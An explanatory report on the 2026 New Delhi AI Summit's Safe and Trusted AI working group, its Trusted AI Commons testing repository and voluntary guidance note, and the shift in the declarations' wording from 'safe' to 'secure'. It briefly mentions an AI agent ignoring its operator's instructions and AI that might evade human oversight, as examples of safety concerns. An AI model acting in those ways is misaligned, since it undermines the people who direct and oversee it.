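# The Safe and Trusted AI Working Group at the 2026 New Delhi AI Summit

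## What the working group was and what it produced

The Safe and Trusted AI working group was one of seven international groups that prepared the India AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. India chaired the group, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs, and its members were all states or international organisations. The group produced two documents. One is a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary shared repository of tools, benchmarks and good practice for testing AI systems. The other is a voluntary guidance note listing the issues that a national AI policy should address.

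The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025. Participation grew from 27 countries in 2023 to over a hundred in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The subject also widened, from existential risk at Bletchley to the everyday effects of AI in New Delhi (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). India was the first developing country to host, and more than half a million people came in person, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The Indian IT ministry arranged the summit around the three themes, or sutras, of People, Planet and Progress.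 It gave the preparatory work to seven working groups, or chakras, on human capital, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. An Indian official or academic chaired each group, usually alongside one or two partner countries.

### Mandate, chairs and members

The Indian government described the group's purpose broadly. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau, focuses on "globally trusted AI systems" with transparency, accountability and shared safeguards. The group's practical task was to strengthen countries' capacity to govern AI and to let them learn from each other. The bureau's earlier release, *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025), gives more detail on the concerns behind the mandate (fairness,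 accountability and misuse) and on the need for frameworks that are "scalable, enforceable, and suited to diverse global contexts". However, nothing the group went on to produce is enforceable. Neither document singles out frontier AI.

Balaraman Ravindran, the chair, heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, in Chennai. He had already led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. His co-chairs were Yoichi Iida of Japan and Ambassador Garcia of Brazil. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, Ravindran recalled that the three chairs never disagreed about the substance of the two outputs, only about mechanisms and wording, and that all three began from the view that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI. His account is believable,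 even though chairs tend to remember their groups kindly, because the texts ask so little of anyone that there was little of substance to dispute.

Companies were not members. When Nidhi Singh spoke of a diversity of stakeholders, Ravindran interrupted to say that the group consisted of country representatives and international organisations. The number of participants is less clear. In December 2025 an official of the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme behind the summit, said that each of the seven groups had experts from 112 countries and international organisations (IIT Madras, 2025). The press office later gave a figure of over 100 countries for all seven groups together, which seems more likely. NeGD, the government's e-governance division, describes the job of every working group as exploring policy ideas and sharing good practice, which falls well short of negotiating an agreement.

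### From Chennai to New Delhi

The working groups deliberated from October 2025 to January 2026, according to researcher Sunil Abraham's reference page, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The Safe and Trusted AI group met in Chennai on 10 and 11 December, alongside a public conclave at IIT Madras. The host was the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), which Ravindran also heads.

In the programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, the organisers asked two questions. The first was whether there was a need for, and interest in, an open repository for AI safety with a focus on developing countries. It might hold datasets, benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule), software tools, best practices and governance protocols. The second was how governments in developing countries could turn principles of AI governance into mechanisms that work in their own conditions.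 The February outputs correspond to these questions. The repository became the Trusted AI Commons, and the discussion of governance led to the guidance note.

Each question had a public panel and a closed-door roundtable with about 20 people in the room and others online. In the morning, the panel discussed the repository while the roundtable next door discussed governance guidelines. After lunch, the two sessions swapped subjects.

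Companies were not members of the group, but they were prominent on this programme. For the panel on the repository, CeRAI listed speakers from Infosys, Microsoft Research and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, along with an official from the UK's AI Security Institute. For the panel on governance, it listed Microsoft, Anthropic and Wipro. Both line-ups were marked "TBD", so they are better evidence of whom the organisers wanted than of who attended. IIT Madras confirms that both panels took place and that Peter Mattson gave a keynote by video link. His talk was titled "AI Safety Commons". Mattson founded MLCommons, which maintains shared benchmarks with funding from AI companies and was the nearest existing model for the group's main project. In the interview, Ravindran cited MLCommons as proof that competitors can pool this kind of work. He also recalled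 that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea of the repository when the organisers suggested it.

The repository's name changed twice. In Chennai it was the AI Safety Commons. In early February Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, told The Economic Times about a "Trust Commons". It would cover bias mitigation, the regulation of deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that pass for real) and the watermarking of AI-generated content with hidden or visible signals that identify it later. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety* reported that he also spoke of a common funding facility for this and other shared resources. By the time leaders adopted their declaration on 19 February, the name was Trusted AI Commons. The declaration does not mention a funding facility, deepfakes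 or watermarks.

Diplomats had worked on that declaration beforehand. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to member states' delegations, already had the final opening lines, with a blank for the number of countries. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published on 21 February covers the working group's outputs in one sentence, in which the signatories "recognize the development" of a "voluntary and non-binding" Trusted AI Commons and mention "its voluntary guidance note".

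By June the repository had still not opened. Ravindran said then that the organisers had begun to gather resources and would announce it soon, but that the Commons had not received enough money to do its own development work.

### What an endorsement commits a state to

A state could endorse the declaration, the working group's own documents, or both. When the declaration came out, 86 countries had endorsed it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *India AI Summit*, a commentary by Varsha Radhakrishnan of the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi, counts far fewer backers for the framework for the Trusted AI Commons: UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan,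 Nigeria, Singapore and the UK. The United States endorsed the declaration but not the framework. Nidhi Singh also gives a figure of 22 countries for the guidance note. The same states may have backed both documents, or the count for one may have been mistakenly applied to the other.

The framework and the note are voluntary and non-binding, so endorsing them creates no duties, unlike a treaty, under which other states can complain of a breach. Nigeria, for example, endorsed the framework. Its government can use the shared tools to test a system before buying it, add tools of its own, or ignore the repository. It can pass a strict AI law next year or pass none. None of these choices would break a promise, and no outside body has the power to check. Nigeria has publicly stated its support for the project, which may help officials who want to argue for testing at home and gives other governments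 a statement they can quote back to it.

Ravindran defends this design. He said that almost none of the countries that supported the note would have done so if it had been prescriptive, and that a single set of rules would not suit countries with such different concerns. About 90 countries accepted a declaration that merely recognises the Commons, but only about a quarter as many signed the framework itself, even though it also imposed no obligations. This is some evidence for his view, though the gap may have other causes, such as how hard India's diplomats pressed for each signature. His argument explains why the texts are weak, but it doesn't show that they are worth having. Radhakrishnan worries that a repository will not lead to AI that people can trust without a binding agreement to audit the systems governments and companies deploy, though whether she is right depends mostly on whether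 anyone uses the tools.

### Four things that pass for the summit's safety track

Since February, Ravindran has had to answer the charge that India dropped safety from the summit's agenda. He replied that more than 60 per cent of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters, and he also cited the pledges from AI companies and the various deliverables. His answer groups together things that different people produced and that have different consequences. The percentage gives little idea of what states agreed, because it counts events about access as well as safety, and a panel discussion commits nobody to anything.

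The working group's own outputs are the smallest part. One of them is the framework for the Trusted AI Commons, which came out of the group's deliberations. States endorsed the framework by name, and it has its own entry in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of a dozen summit documents.

Sessions under the group's theme were far more numerous and much looser. At one of them, research and civil society organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*, Urvashi Aneja, who directs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, opened the session by pointing out that developing countries are putting AI into hospitals, schools and government offices while having little part in the world's safety institutions. Ravindran, who helped build the network, calls it an unofficial deliverable. It has the IndiaAI Mission's approval,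 but no state backs it. Some events were less closely linked to the theme. On IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* page, the organisers say a coding workshop for medical staff at a military college in Pune supported Safe and Trusted AI, among other themes.

The companies made their pledges separately. On 19 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit* describes as a shared voluntary framework for global and Indian AI companies. CPPR counts thirteen signatories, and Ravindran mentions two companies that declined. The signatories promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, to give governments evidence for policy, and to strengthen the evaluation (structured testing) of their systems across languages and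 cultures. They are to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which South Centre explains is also voluntary. The second pledge is close to the working group's interests, but states that endorsed the Trusted AI Commons have no say over whether the companies keep it.

India's domestic policy is the easiest of the four to mistake for the group's work, partly because of the name. "Safe and Trusted AI" is also a branch of the IndiaAI Mission, and the Press Information Bureau's summit briefing listed that branch's 13 Indian research projects on responsible AI and the new IndiaAI Safety Institute under the same heading as the international group. The main example of domestic policy is India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released shortly before the summit. They set out a new governance group and an expert committee for India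 and have no force elsewhere. The guidelines are linked to the working group through Ravindran, who led their drafting and then chaired the group. He said that the first draft of the guidance note borrowed principles from the Indian text, though the final note is about issues and does not copy it. He suggests treating the guidelines as one example of how a country might turn the note into national policy.

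Keeping these strands apart makes it possible to see how far four subjects that came up around the summit got into the texts.

| Subject | In the leaders' declaration | In the working group's two documents | Where else it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Yes, as shared tools and benchmarks | Yes, the main purpose of the Commons | Company pledge on testing across languages; launch of the research network |
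| Bias | No | Yes, as methods for reducing it in the Commons | Abhishek Singh's interview; Indian research projects |
| Techno-legal tools | Only a general phrase about "technical solutions" | Indirectly, through principles from India's guidelines | India's guidelines |
| Deepfakes | No | Not among the contents that CPPR and Ravindran describe | Abhishek Singh's interview |

Evaluation capacity, meaning a country's ability to test AI systems for itself, was the first question in Chennai and became the group's main project, although without the money that Abhishek Singh had talked about. The leaders did not mention bias, meaning systematic differences in how well or how fairly a system serves different groups. However, CPPR lists methods for reducing bias among the resources for the Commons, along with auditing instruments and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults).

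"Techno-legal" describes governance in which technical features built into AI systems carry out part of a legal duty. The term comes from Indian policy, and the Press Information Bureau uses it to describe the national guidelines. Ravindran played it down, saying that the technology is not ready yet, so the guidelines also rely on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting. Parts of that wider scheme were included in the guidance note. Less than three weeks before the summit, the head of the IndiaAI Mission listed work on deepfakes among the purposes of the Commons, but of the items on his list, only bias mitigation is among the contents that CPPR describes.

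## What "safe", "secure" and "trusted" meant

India named the working group "Safe and Trusted AI", but the leaders' declaration puts its work under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". This changes the meaning, because safety and security cover different harms. Trust is also separate from both, since people can trust a system that is neither safe nor secure.

### Four definitions and two hard cases

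Safety means that an AI system does not cause unacceptable harm through failure, misuse or loss of control. Security means protecting AI systems from attack, and protecting states and people from hostile use of AI. The two overlap when AI is misused, for example when a model helps someone plan a cyberattack. A hospital system that misreads a scan, or an AI agent that ignores its operator's instructions, is only a safety problem because there is no attacker.

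*AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) defines AI safety as the efforts to make systems work reliably, securely and without harm, which makes security part of safety. Sengupta also describes a disagreement over which harms count. Some people mainly have in mind catastrophes from highly capable systems, while many civil society groups and governments in developing countries have in mind present-day discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. All of these are safety problems if safety means the absence of unacceptable harm.

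Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. Trustworthiness consists of the properties and evidence that justify that reliance. Sengupta makes much the same distinction and cites 2004 research on automation in which trust strongly influenced whether people relied on machines too much or too little.

Suppose patients in a rural district ask a medical chatbot for advice in their own language, Bhojpuri. Its developer tested it thoroughly in English, but it gets dosages wrong more often in Bhojpuri. The patients trust it because it is fluent, polite and free. It may also be secure, since nobody has tampered with it. But it is not trustworthy in Bhojpuri, because the English tests are poor evidence of how it performs in that language. It is harder to say whether it is unsafe, because if the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, patients may be better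 off with advice that is sometimes wrong than with none. To find out, someone would have to measure the errors and compare them with what happens to patients who have no chatbot.

Suppose a university lab builds a tool to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis and tests it carefully on images from local hospitals. It works well, but the results are in a technical report that no hospital has read, and doctors don't use it. Their refusal is sensible, because they haven't seen the tests and have no good reason to rely on the tool. Evidence gives people good reason to rely on a tool only if they can get the evidence or know that someone competent has checked it. Making evidence available and checking it is a job for institutions. According to the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026), trust covers far more than technical robustness, including privacy, accountability and incident reporting,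 and it depends on bodies that test systems and share what they learn across borders.

The chatbot needs better Bhojpuri or a warning that makes patients rely on it less, while the X-ray tool needs publicity. A general campaign to raise trust in AI would therefore help the X-ray tool but make the chatbot more dangerous.

How often people use AI also doesn't show how much they trust it. In a survey that Sengupta cites, 66 per cent of respondents used AI with some regularity, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Neither figure measures whether the systems deserve trust.

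### Ravindran's definition of trust

In his June 2026 interview, Ravindran summarized the idea behind the summit's work as "Trust is broader than safety" (Singh and Ravindran). He said AI should be safe and also be seen as safe.

A system's safety depends on what it does to people, while its perceived safety depends on what they believe about it. "Broader" is also a slightly odd word for the combination, because fewer systems will qualify if they must both be safe and look safe. Trust in the ordinary sense doesn't include safety, since the chatbot's patients trust it whether or not it is safe.

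Ravindran still has a point, because safety does little good if nobody knows about it, as with the X-ray tool. He said that many of the countries planning to adopt AI were looking for assurances and support. He clearly wants AI to be both safe and trusted, but trust is much easier to produce and measure. A ministry can survey public confidence in a few weeks. Finding out how often a chatbot gives harmful advice in Bhojpuri takes clinicians who speak the language, a good set of test questions and access to the system, so an official under pressure to show progress will be drawn to the survey.

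A government or company that pursues only the appearance of trustworthiness can increase harm. If the chatbot gives harmful advice in 2 per cent of consultations, for example, 10,000 consultations a month will produce 200 harmful cases. If the health minister then endorses the chatbot and use rises to 50,000 consultations, there will be 1,000 cases a month, even though the chatbot is no worse. Patients are badly placed to notice the errors, because those who ask about a dosage usually don't know the right one. If the errors come out, people may also stop using tools that work.

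### What the leaders recognised

The declaration's passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" is three sentences long. At the start, in the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for building trust and getting the most benefit from the technology. They are right to treat trust as a result of good systems, and their wording is clearer than Ravindran's formula. But they don't define any of the three adjectives, so no government could use the sentence to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

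They go on to note that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects", and they recognise the importance of four things:

- security in AI systems
- voluntary measures led by industry
- the adoption of technical solutions
- policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest

No particular party is required to adopt the technical solutions, and it is unclear who should adopt them, by when, or what problems they should solve.

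In the last sentence, the signatories "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons, but they only "take note of" most of the other groups' outputs, such as the charter on access to AI resources. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something implies no approval, so "recognize" is slightly more favorable.

Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. The criticism is fair for this passage. The signatories name no danger the public might need protection from, and the words "risk", "harm" and "misuse" do not appear anywhere in the declaration.

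One phrase in the New Delhi text closely resembles a passage in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the signatories affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". The New Delhi drafters probably worked from the Bletchley text or something derived from it. If so, they changed risks to security aspects and urgency to importance, and left out the actions to address the risks.

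### Older uses of "trustworthy AI"

Governments were using the term "trustworthy AI" well before the summits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for it in 2019, and the G20 endorsed them. Sengupta summarises them as covering inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists "robust, secure and safe" together among the qualities such systems should have. Sengupta also describes an academic framework with seven requirements: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. Both the OECD and the academic framework treat safety as one part of trustworthiness. Neither list includes being seen as safe, although transparency should help with that.

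This gives India's defenders a decent argument. If trustworthy AI is safe by definition, leaders who call for trustworthy AI have already called for safe AI. The argument would be stronger if the leaders had pointed to a definition. In Seoul they welcomed the updated OECD principles, and in Paris they at least acknowledged the OECD's work, but in New Delhi they mentioned only "existing international and other initiatives". Defenders also can't use this argument to explain why the leaders kept "secure" and "robust", which are just as much a part of the OECD's idea of trustworthiness.

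Before New Delhi, "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" often appeared together. They were in the title of a 2023 US executive order, now defunct, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. They were also in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution that leaders cited in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) uses the three words together twice. In New Delhi, the wording became "secure, trustworthy and robust".

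"Robust" covers part of what is lost. It normally means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar or difficult conditions, so a chatbot that does well in English and badly in Bhojpuri is arguably not robust. But a system can be secure and robust and still do harm. For example, a hiring tool that no hacker can break into could consistently mark down women's applications.

### How "safe" became "secure"

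The negotiators settled the wording before the leaders met. The revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February already had the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" above the same text that the leaders adopted nine days later. The version sent out on 13 February for the EU's formal approval kept this wording (Council of the EU). Neither draft shows who asked for "secure".

The working group probably didn't dislike the word "safety". According to Sengupta, it wanted to spread AI safety tools, cooperate on putting safety and trust into practice, and build up safety research in more countries. Its concerns were algorithmic bias, misinformation, errors by autonomous systems and unexpected model behaviour, most of which can cause harm without an attacker. India's government doesn't seem to have disliked the word either, since it announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025.

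A more likely explanation is that "secure" was easier than "safe" for the United Kingdom and the United States to sign, because both had recently removed "safety" from the names of their own AI institutes. Both had also stayed out of the Paris statement. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) recounts that the British government complained that the Paris text was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security, while the US vice-president warned against excessive regulation. Days later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of these institutes dropped "safety" that December and is now the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation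 and Science.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. Washington mainly wanted to avoid global governance of AI, which Dawn reported that the US "totally" rejected. A declaration without obligations met that demand, whatever it was called. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea also kept the word "safety" in the names of their AI institutes, and Australia set up an AI safety institute in November 2025.

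It is also unclear how much the British institute changed along with its name. Tejas Bharadwaj, who wrote the essay on safety in the collection by Singh and colleagues, thinks its focus broadened to include risks with security implications. Sengupta thinks it narrowed towards security priorities and away from wider effects on society. Sengupta's reading seems closer to the truth, because the Bletchley signatories had already named cybersecurity and biotechnology as concerns, and by Bharadwaj's own account the institutes have moved on from bias and freedom of speech. But the name is weak evidence of the institute's daily work, and Sengupta describes the renamed institute's mandate as research on the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, which goes well beyond security.

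### Counting "safety"

Bharadwaj also counted references to "AI safety" in the declarations of the four summits and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The declarations show the same overall decline, but his figures match the number of times "safe" or "safety" occurs, not the phrase "AI safety". The Seoul count reaches 14 only if it includes the title and the word "safeguards". The other columns below exclude titles.

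| Summit | Count by Singh and colleagues | "Safe" or "safety" | "AI safety" | "Risk", including "risk-based" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 18 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact phrase appears most often in the Seoul text, which is much shorter than Bletchley's. Both uses in the Paris text refer to the past. One is part of the Bletchley summit's name, and the other is in a sentence praising earlier cooperation.

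The sharp fall in mentions of risk after Bletchley is misleading, because Bharadwaj's count for Seoul covers only the leaders' declaration. The day after leaders adopted it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, which is included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They wrote in detail about AI that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that might evade human oversight. India signed this statement, though not the leaders' declaration. The ministers also paired safety with security four times and did not treat them as alternatives. India was therefore not the first to bring security into the discussion, contrary to what Bharadwaj suggests.

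A word count also counts a summit's name the same as a promise, so the difference between 15 and 14 means nothing, and the drop to 6 means little more. The zero is better evidence, because diplomats describing the work of a group called Safe and Trusted AI are unlikely to have left out "safe" by accident. They also didn't use "risk", "harm" or "misuse", so they didn't make the same point in other words.

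Despite the zero in the declaration, safety still played a part in the discussions in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, which describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Oddly, its first evidence is the declaration's sentence on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) summarises the draft as a call for "safe and trustworthy" AI, though the draft had "secure". If specialists treat the two words as interchangeable, the change probably lost India little support among governments that wanted safety in the text, and it may have helped win over those that didn't.

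## The Trusted AI Commons: a shared repository of testing tools

The Framework for the Trusted AI Commons, as quoted in CPPR's commentary, says that countries broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI, but "their translation into practice remains constrained by limited mechanisms for implementation". It also blames unequal access to resources, technical support and capable institutions.

Others had already reached this diagnosis. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, noted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that nearly every country endorses some set of AI principles, and that participants in its discussions wanted benchmarks and testing frameworks to put them into practice. The OECD had gone further. For its *From principles to practice*, a working group spent a year on a framework that helps people choose a tool for their own purpose, and attached a live database of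 tools to it.

A lack of tools is only part of the reason that principles are not put into practice. A health official can agree that a chatbot should be fair and still not know how to check whether it is. But if no law or superior requires a ministry to test the systems it buys, it may not do so, even with good free tools. The Commons could make testing cheaper, which would help ministries that already want to test and perhaps persuade a few others to try it.

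### What it would hold and who would run it

CPPR lists five kinds of resource: evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. For a bank's system that screens loan applications, a benchmark would be a set of sample applications with a rule for scoring the system's decisions, and an evaluation tool would be the software that feeds them in and records the results. A red-teaming framework would give testers ways to provoke failures, such as submitting two applications that differ only in the applicant's surname. An auditing instrument might be a list of documents for an outside examiner to demand from the bank. If the examiner found that the system treated women unfairly, the bank would need the methods for reducing bias.

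The drafters planned a federated repository, a design in which each organisation normally keeps and updates its own tools and a shared catalogue points users to them. In the Singh and Ravindran interview, Ravindran instead described one central repository for resources now scattered across separate projects. The two descriptions are consistent if only the catalogue is central. That would be cheap to run, but the owners would have to maintain their own tools. If a university lab loses its grant, its benchmark could stay in the catalogue for years after the software has stopped working.

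The design is also modular, so a country can adapt one tool to its own rules and leave the rest. Kenya might use a fairness test when it buys software for government offices, while Brazil might write the same test into law. Results become harder to compare, though, if each country changes the questions. A score of 80 per cent in Kenya would no longer mean the same as 80 per cent in Brazil, and a regulator couldn't simply rely on another country's results.

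India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and networks of volunteers would contribute the resources. This is a minimal structure for a field in which, by Ravindran's account, the risks can change within weeks. Volunteers may be able to add tools between meetings, but removing them could take longer. Benchmarks become less reliable over time because developers' training data often includes public test questions, and a model that has seen the answers scores higher than it should. If only the steering group can withdraw a benchmark, a worthless one could stay in the catalogue for six months.

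### From "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons"

The repository's name changed more than its substance between December 2025 and February 2026. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs clearly leaves out only one of the items CeRAI had suggested in Chennai, governance protocols, probably because the guidance note now covered governance. The declaration doesn't name datasets either, but "technical resources" could include them.

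The leaders also left out the focus on developing countries that the Chennai organisers had wanted, and instead described resources "that all can access and adapt to their contexts". The project itself seems to have kept that focus. CPPR describes the repository as open to everyone but designed especially for countries short of resources, and Ravindran still says it is meant to address the lack of tests suited to developing countries.

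Dropping "safety" from the name does not seem to have removed any safety tools from the plan, which still includes red-teaming frameworks. Even specialists paid little attention to the change. Two months after the summit, Singh and colleagues still called the proposal the AI Safety Commons.

### A separate commons for use cases

People often confuse the Trusted AI Commons with the Global AI Impact Commons, which came from the summit's working group on economic growth and social good. The Impact Commons is a library of AI projects that have worked somewhere and others might copy. Ravindran gives the example of someone searching for AI systems that could help achieve an educational goal for their schools. An education ministry might find a reading tutor in the Impact Commons and then look in the Trusted AI Commons for a way to test it.

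The Trusted AI Commons is easily confused with a separate plan for a repository of AI use cases, both because of the names and because of how officials spoke. In 2025 Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, described plans for an open-source repository of use cases in healthcare, agriculture and education. Telecom Live reported this under the headline *India keen on global repository of AI use cases, 'AI commons'*. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) quotes Singh on use cases and then the leaders' sentence on the Trusted AI Commons, as if both were about the same project.

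The OECD's Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI is a closer relative of the Trusted AI Commons than the Impact Commons is.

| | Trusted AI Commons | Global AI Impact Commons | OECD catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Tools, benchmarks and methods for testing AI | Examples of successful AI projects | Tools and metrics, with users' accounts of applying them |
| Typical question | How can we test this chatbot? | What have other countries used in their schools? | Which tool suits our purpose? |
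| Origin | Safe and Trusted AI working group | Working group on economic growth and social good | OECD |
| Leaders' verb in New Delhi | "recognize" | "take note of" | Not mentioned |
| State in June 2026 | Not yet open | Several case studies collected | Running |

### Who endorsed the framework

Sources differ on which document 22 countries endorsed. CPPR attributes the endorsements to the framework, while the written summary of the Singh and Ravindran interview attributes them to the guidance note. Nidhi Singh's spoken introduction is ambiguous because she names both documents and then says "which was endorsed by 22 countries".

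The same 22 countries probably backed both the Commons and the framework. In the declaration, leaders referred to the Commons and "its voluntary guidance note", which suggests that the note came with the repository, and the organisers had good reason to ask each government for one decision rather than two. The figure of 22 is better supported for the framework, because CPPR names seven of the countries.

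One of the seven is Nigeria, which is not on the foreign ministry's list of countries that endorsed the declaration. UNICEF, which CPPR also counts as a backer of the framework, isn't on that list either. If CPPR is right about Nigeria, at most 21 of the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration also backed the framework.

The United States is the only country that CPPR names as absent. Its absence deprives the Commons of political weight and perhaps of help from the US government's testing body, but American companies and universities can still contribute tools. Britain's endorsement partly makes up for the loss, since its AI Security Institute has extensive experience testing advanced models. China and Russia endorsed the declaration. Neither is among the seven framework backers that CPPR names, but either could be among the other 15.

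The Commons' total of 22 is similar to those of the summit's other specialised documents, though far below the 90 for the leaders' text. According to CPPR, 20 countries and UNICEF endorsed an alliance on inclusion, 22 countries signed the charter on access to AI resources, and 24 endorsed principles on reskilling workers. Most governments seem to have signed only the leaders' text, so the low total is weak evidence of what they thought of the Commons in particular.

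### The call for tools and the missing money

On 17 February, during the summit, the OECD and five partners invited developers around the world to submit open-source tools for assessing AI systems. The partners were the India AI Impact Summit, Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and ROOST, a non-profit that works on open-source safety tools. Submissions closed on 31 March. The OECD promised to feature selected tools in its catalogue and said the submissions would also inform the Trusted AI Commons.

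The organisers compared the Commons to open-source antivirus software, which helped people without technical training use early personal computers with confidence. They acknowledged that tools for assessing AI already exist, but said many are proprietary or need an expert to run them. They also pointed out that a system that gives biased medical advice is unsafe even if nobody has hacked it.

A six-week call is a sensible way to find existing tools, but it is too short for anyone to create a health test in a language that lacks one. The Commons may also duplicate the OECD catalogue. In the OECD's *GPAI Council meeting co-chairs' summary statement 2026* (2026), the co-chairs of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works through the OECD, planned both to expand the OECD catalogue through the call and to contribute to the Commons. Ravindran said the OECD had also agreed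 to highlight Commons resources in its own repositories. This will help people find them. But if both sites list mostly the same tools, the Commons will need a selection that serves developing countries better to justify being separate.

Money is the main obstacle to that. Discussing the use-case repository in 2025, Abhishek Singh said that the global funding facility was on the summit's agenda, but the declaration did not establish it. Without money for development work, the Commons will begin by collecting other people's tools and making them easier to find. Singh and colleagues estimate that the summit brought announcements of more than $200 billion in AI investment. Most of that is for things investors expect to profit from, such as data centres, while a test of medical advice in Swahili has no obvious investor.

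The repository still wasn't online when Ravindran gave his interview in June, and he didn't name any tools it would contain. Until the secretariat publishes a catalogue, outsiders can't tell whether the Commons has anything the OECD's lacks.

### A health ministry looks for a test

Suppose the Commons is open and reasonably well stocked, and Tanzania's health ministry wants to buy a chatbot that answers pregnant women's questions in Swahili. The seller reports excellent scores, but only on tests in English. An official searches the Commons and finds an English benchmark of 500 maternal health questions with reference answers, software that puts the questions to a chatbot and records its replies, and a red-teaming guide.

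These save her from having to invent a scoring scheme or pay a consultant to write the software. She learns from the guide that a chatbot may answer a tidy question correctly but get it wrong when a patient misspells a word or leaves out a symptom. She can also ask the company harder questions, because she now knows what a proper test looks like.

But she still has no Swahili test, and translating the 500 questions won't be enough. A benchmark that British doctors wrote for British patients is unlikely to cover preventive malaria treatment, which is routine in pregnancy in Tanzania. Some of its model answers will send women to services that their district doesn't have. Clinicians who speak Swahili must replace these questions, write new answers from the national guidelines and grade the chatbot's replies. The ministry has to supply the staff and money, and it needs access to the version of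 the chatbot on sale.

Suppose the clinicians find ten dangerous replies among the 500, or 2 per cent. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4 per cent. The ministry, not the software, must then decide whether that rate is acceptable, given where women get their advice now, and whether to block some kinds of question. The official can't make the company fix the faults unless a contract or a law gives her that power. If the company later updates the model, she will have to run the test again.

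She may also find nothing useful in the Commons. Ravindran says that the world lacks both tests for developing countries and a good understanding of what safety means there, and the Commons has no money to develop either. Others might fill the gap. MLCommons, the benchmark body, is looking at test suites for underrepresented languages. The companies that signed the New Delhi commitments promised to strengthen their testing in such languages, although they can do that without publishing their tests.

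Ravindran hopes that the Commons will reveal the gaps, so that researchers can work on them. The secretariat could help by recording searches that find nothing. If 15 health ministries had searched for a Swahili test and found none, a foundation would have a good reason to pay for one.

The repository would be most valuable after Tanzania had finished. If the ministry uploaded its Swahili questions and answers, officials in Kenya and Uganda could adapt them for a fraction of the original cost. They would probably also want to talk to the people who wrote them, and a catalogue is a poor substitute for that. The Atlantic Council argues for a federated network of institutions that evaluate systems, develop common methods and share what they learn while respecting local priorities. Such a network would give the officials colleagues to consult, but it would cost far more than a website.

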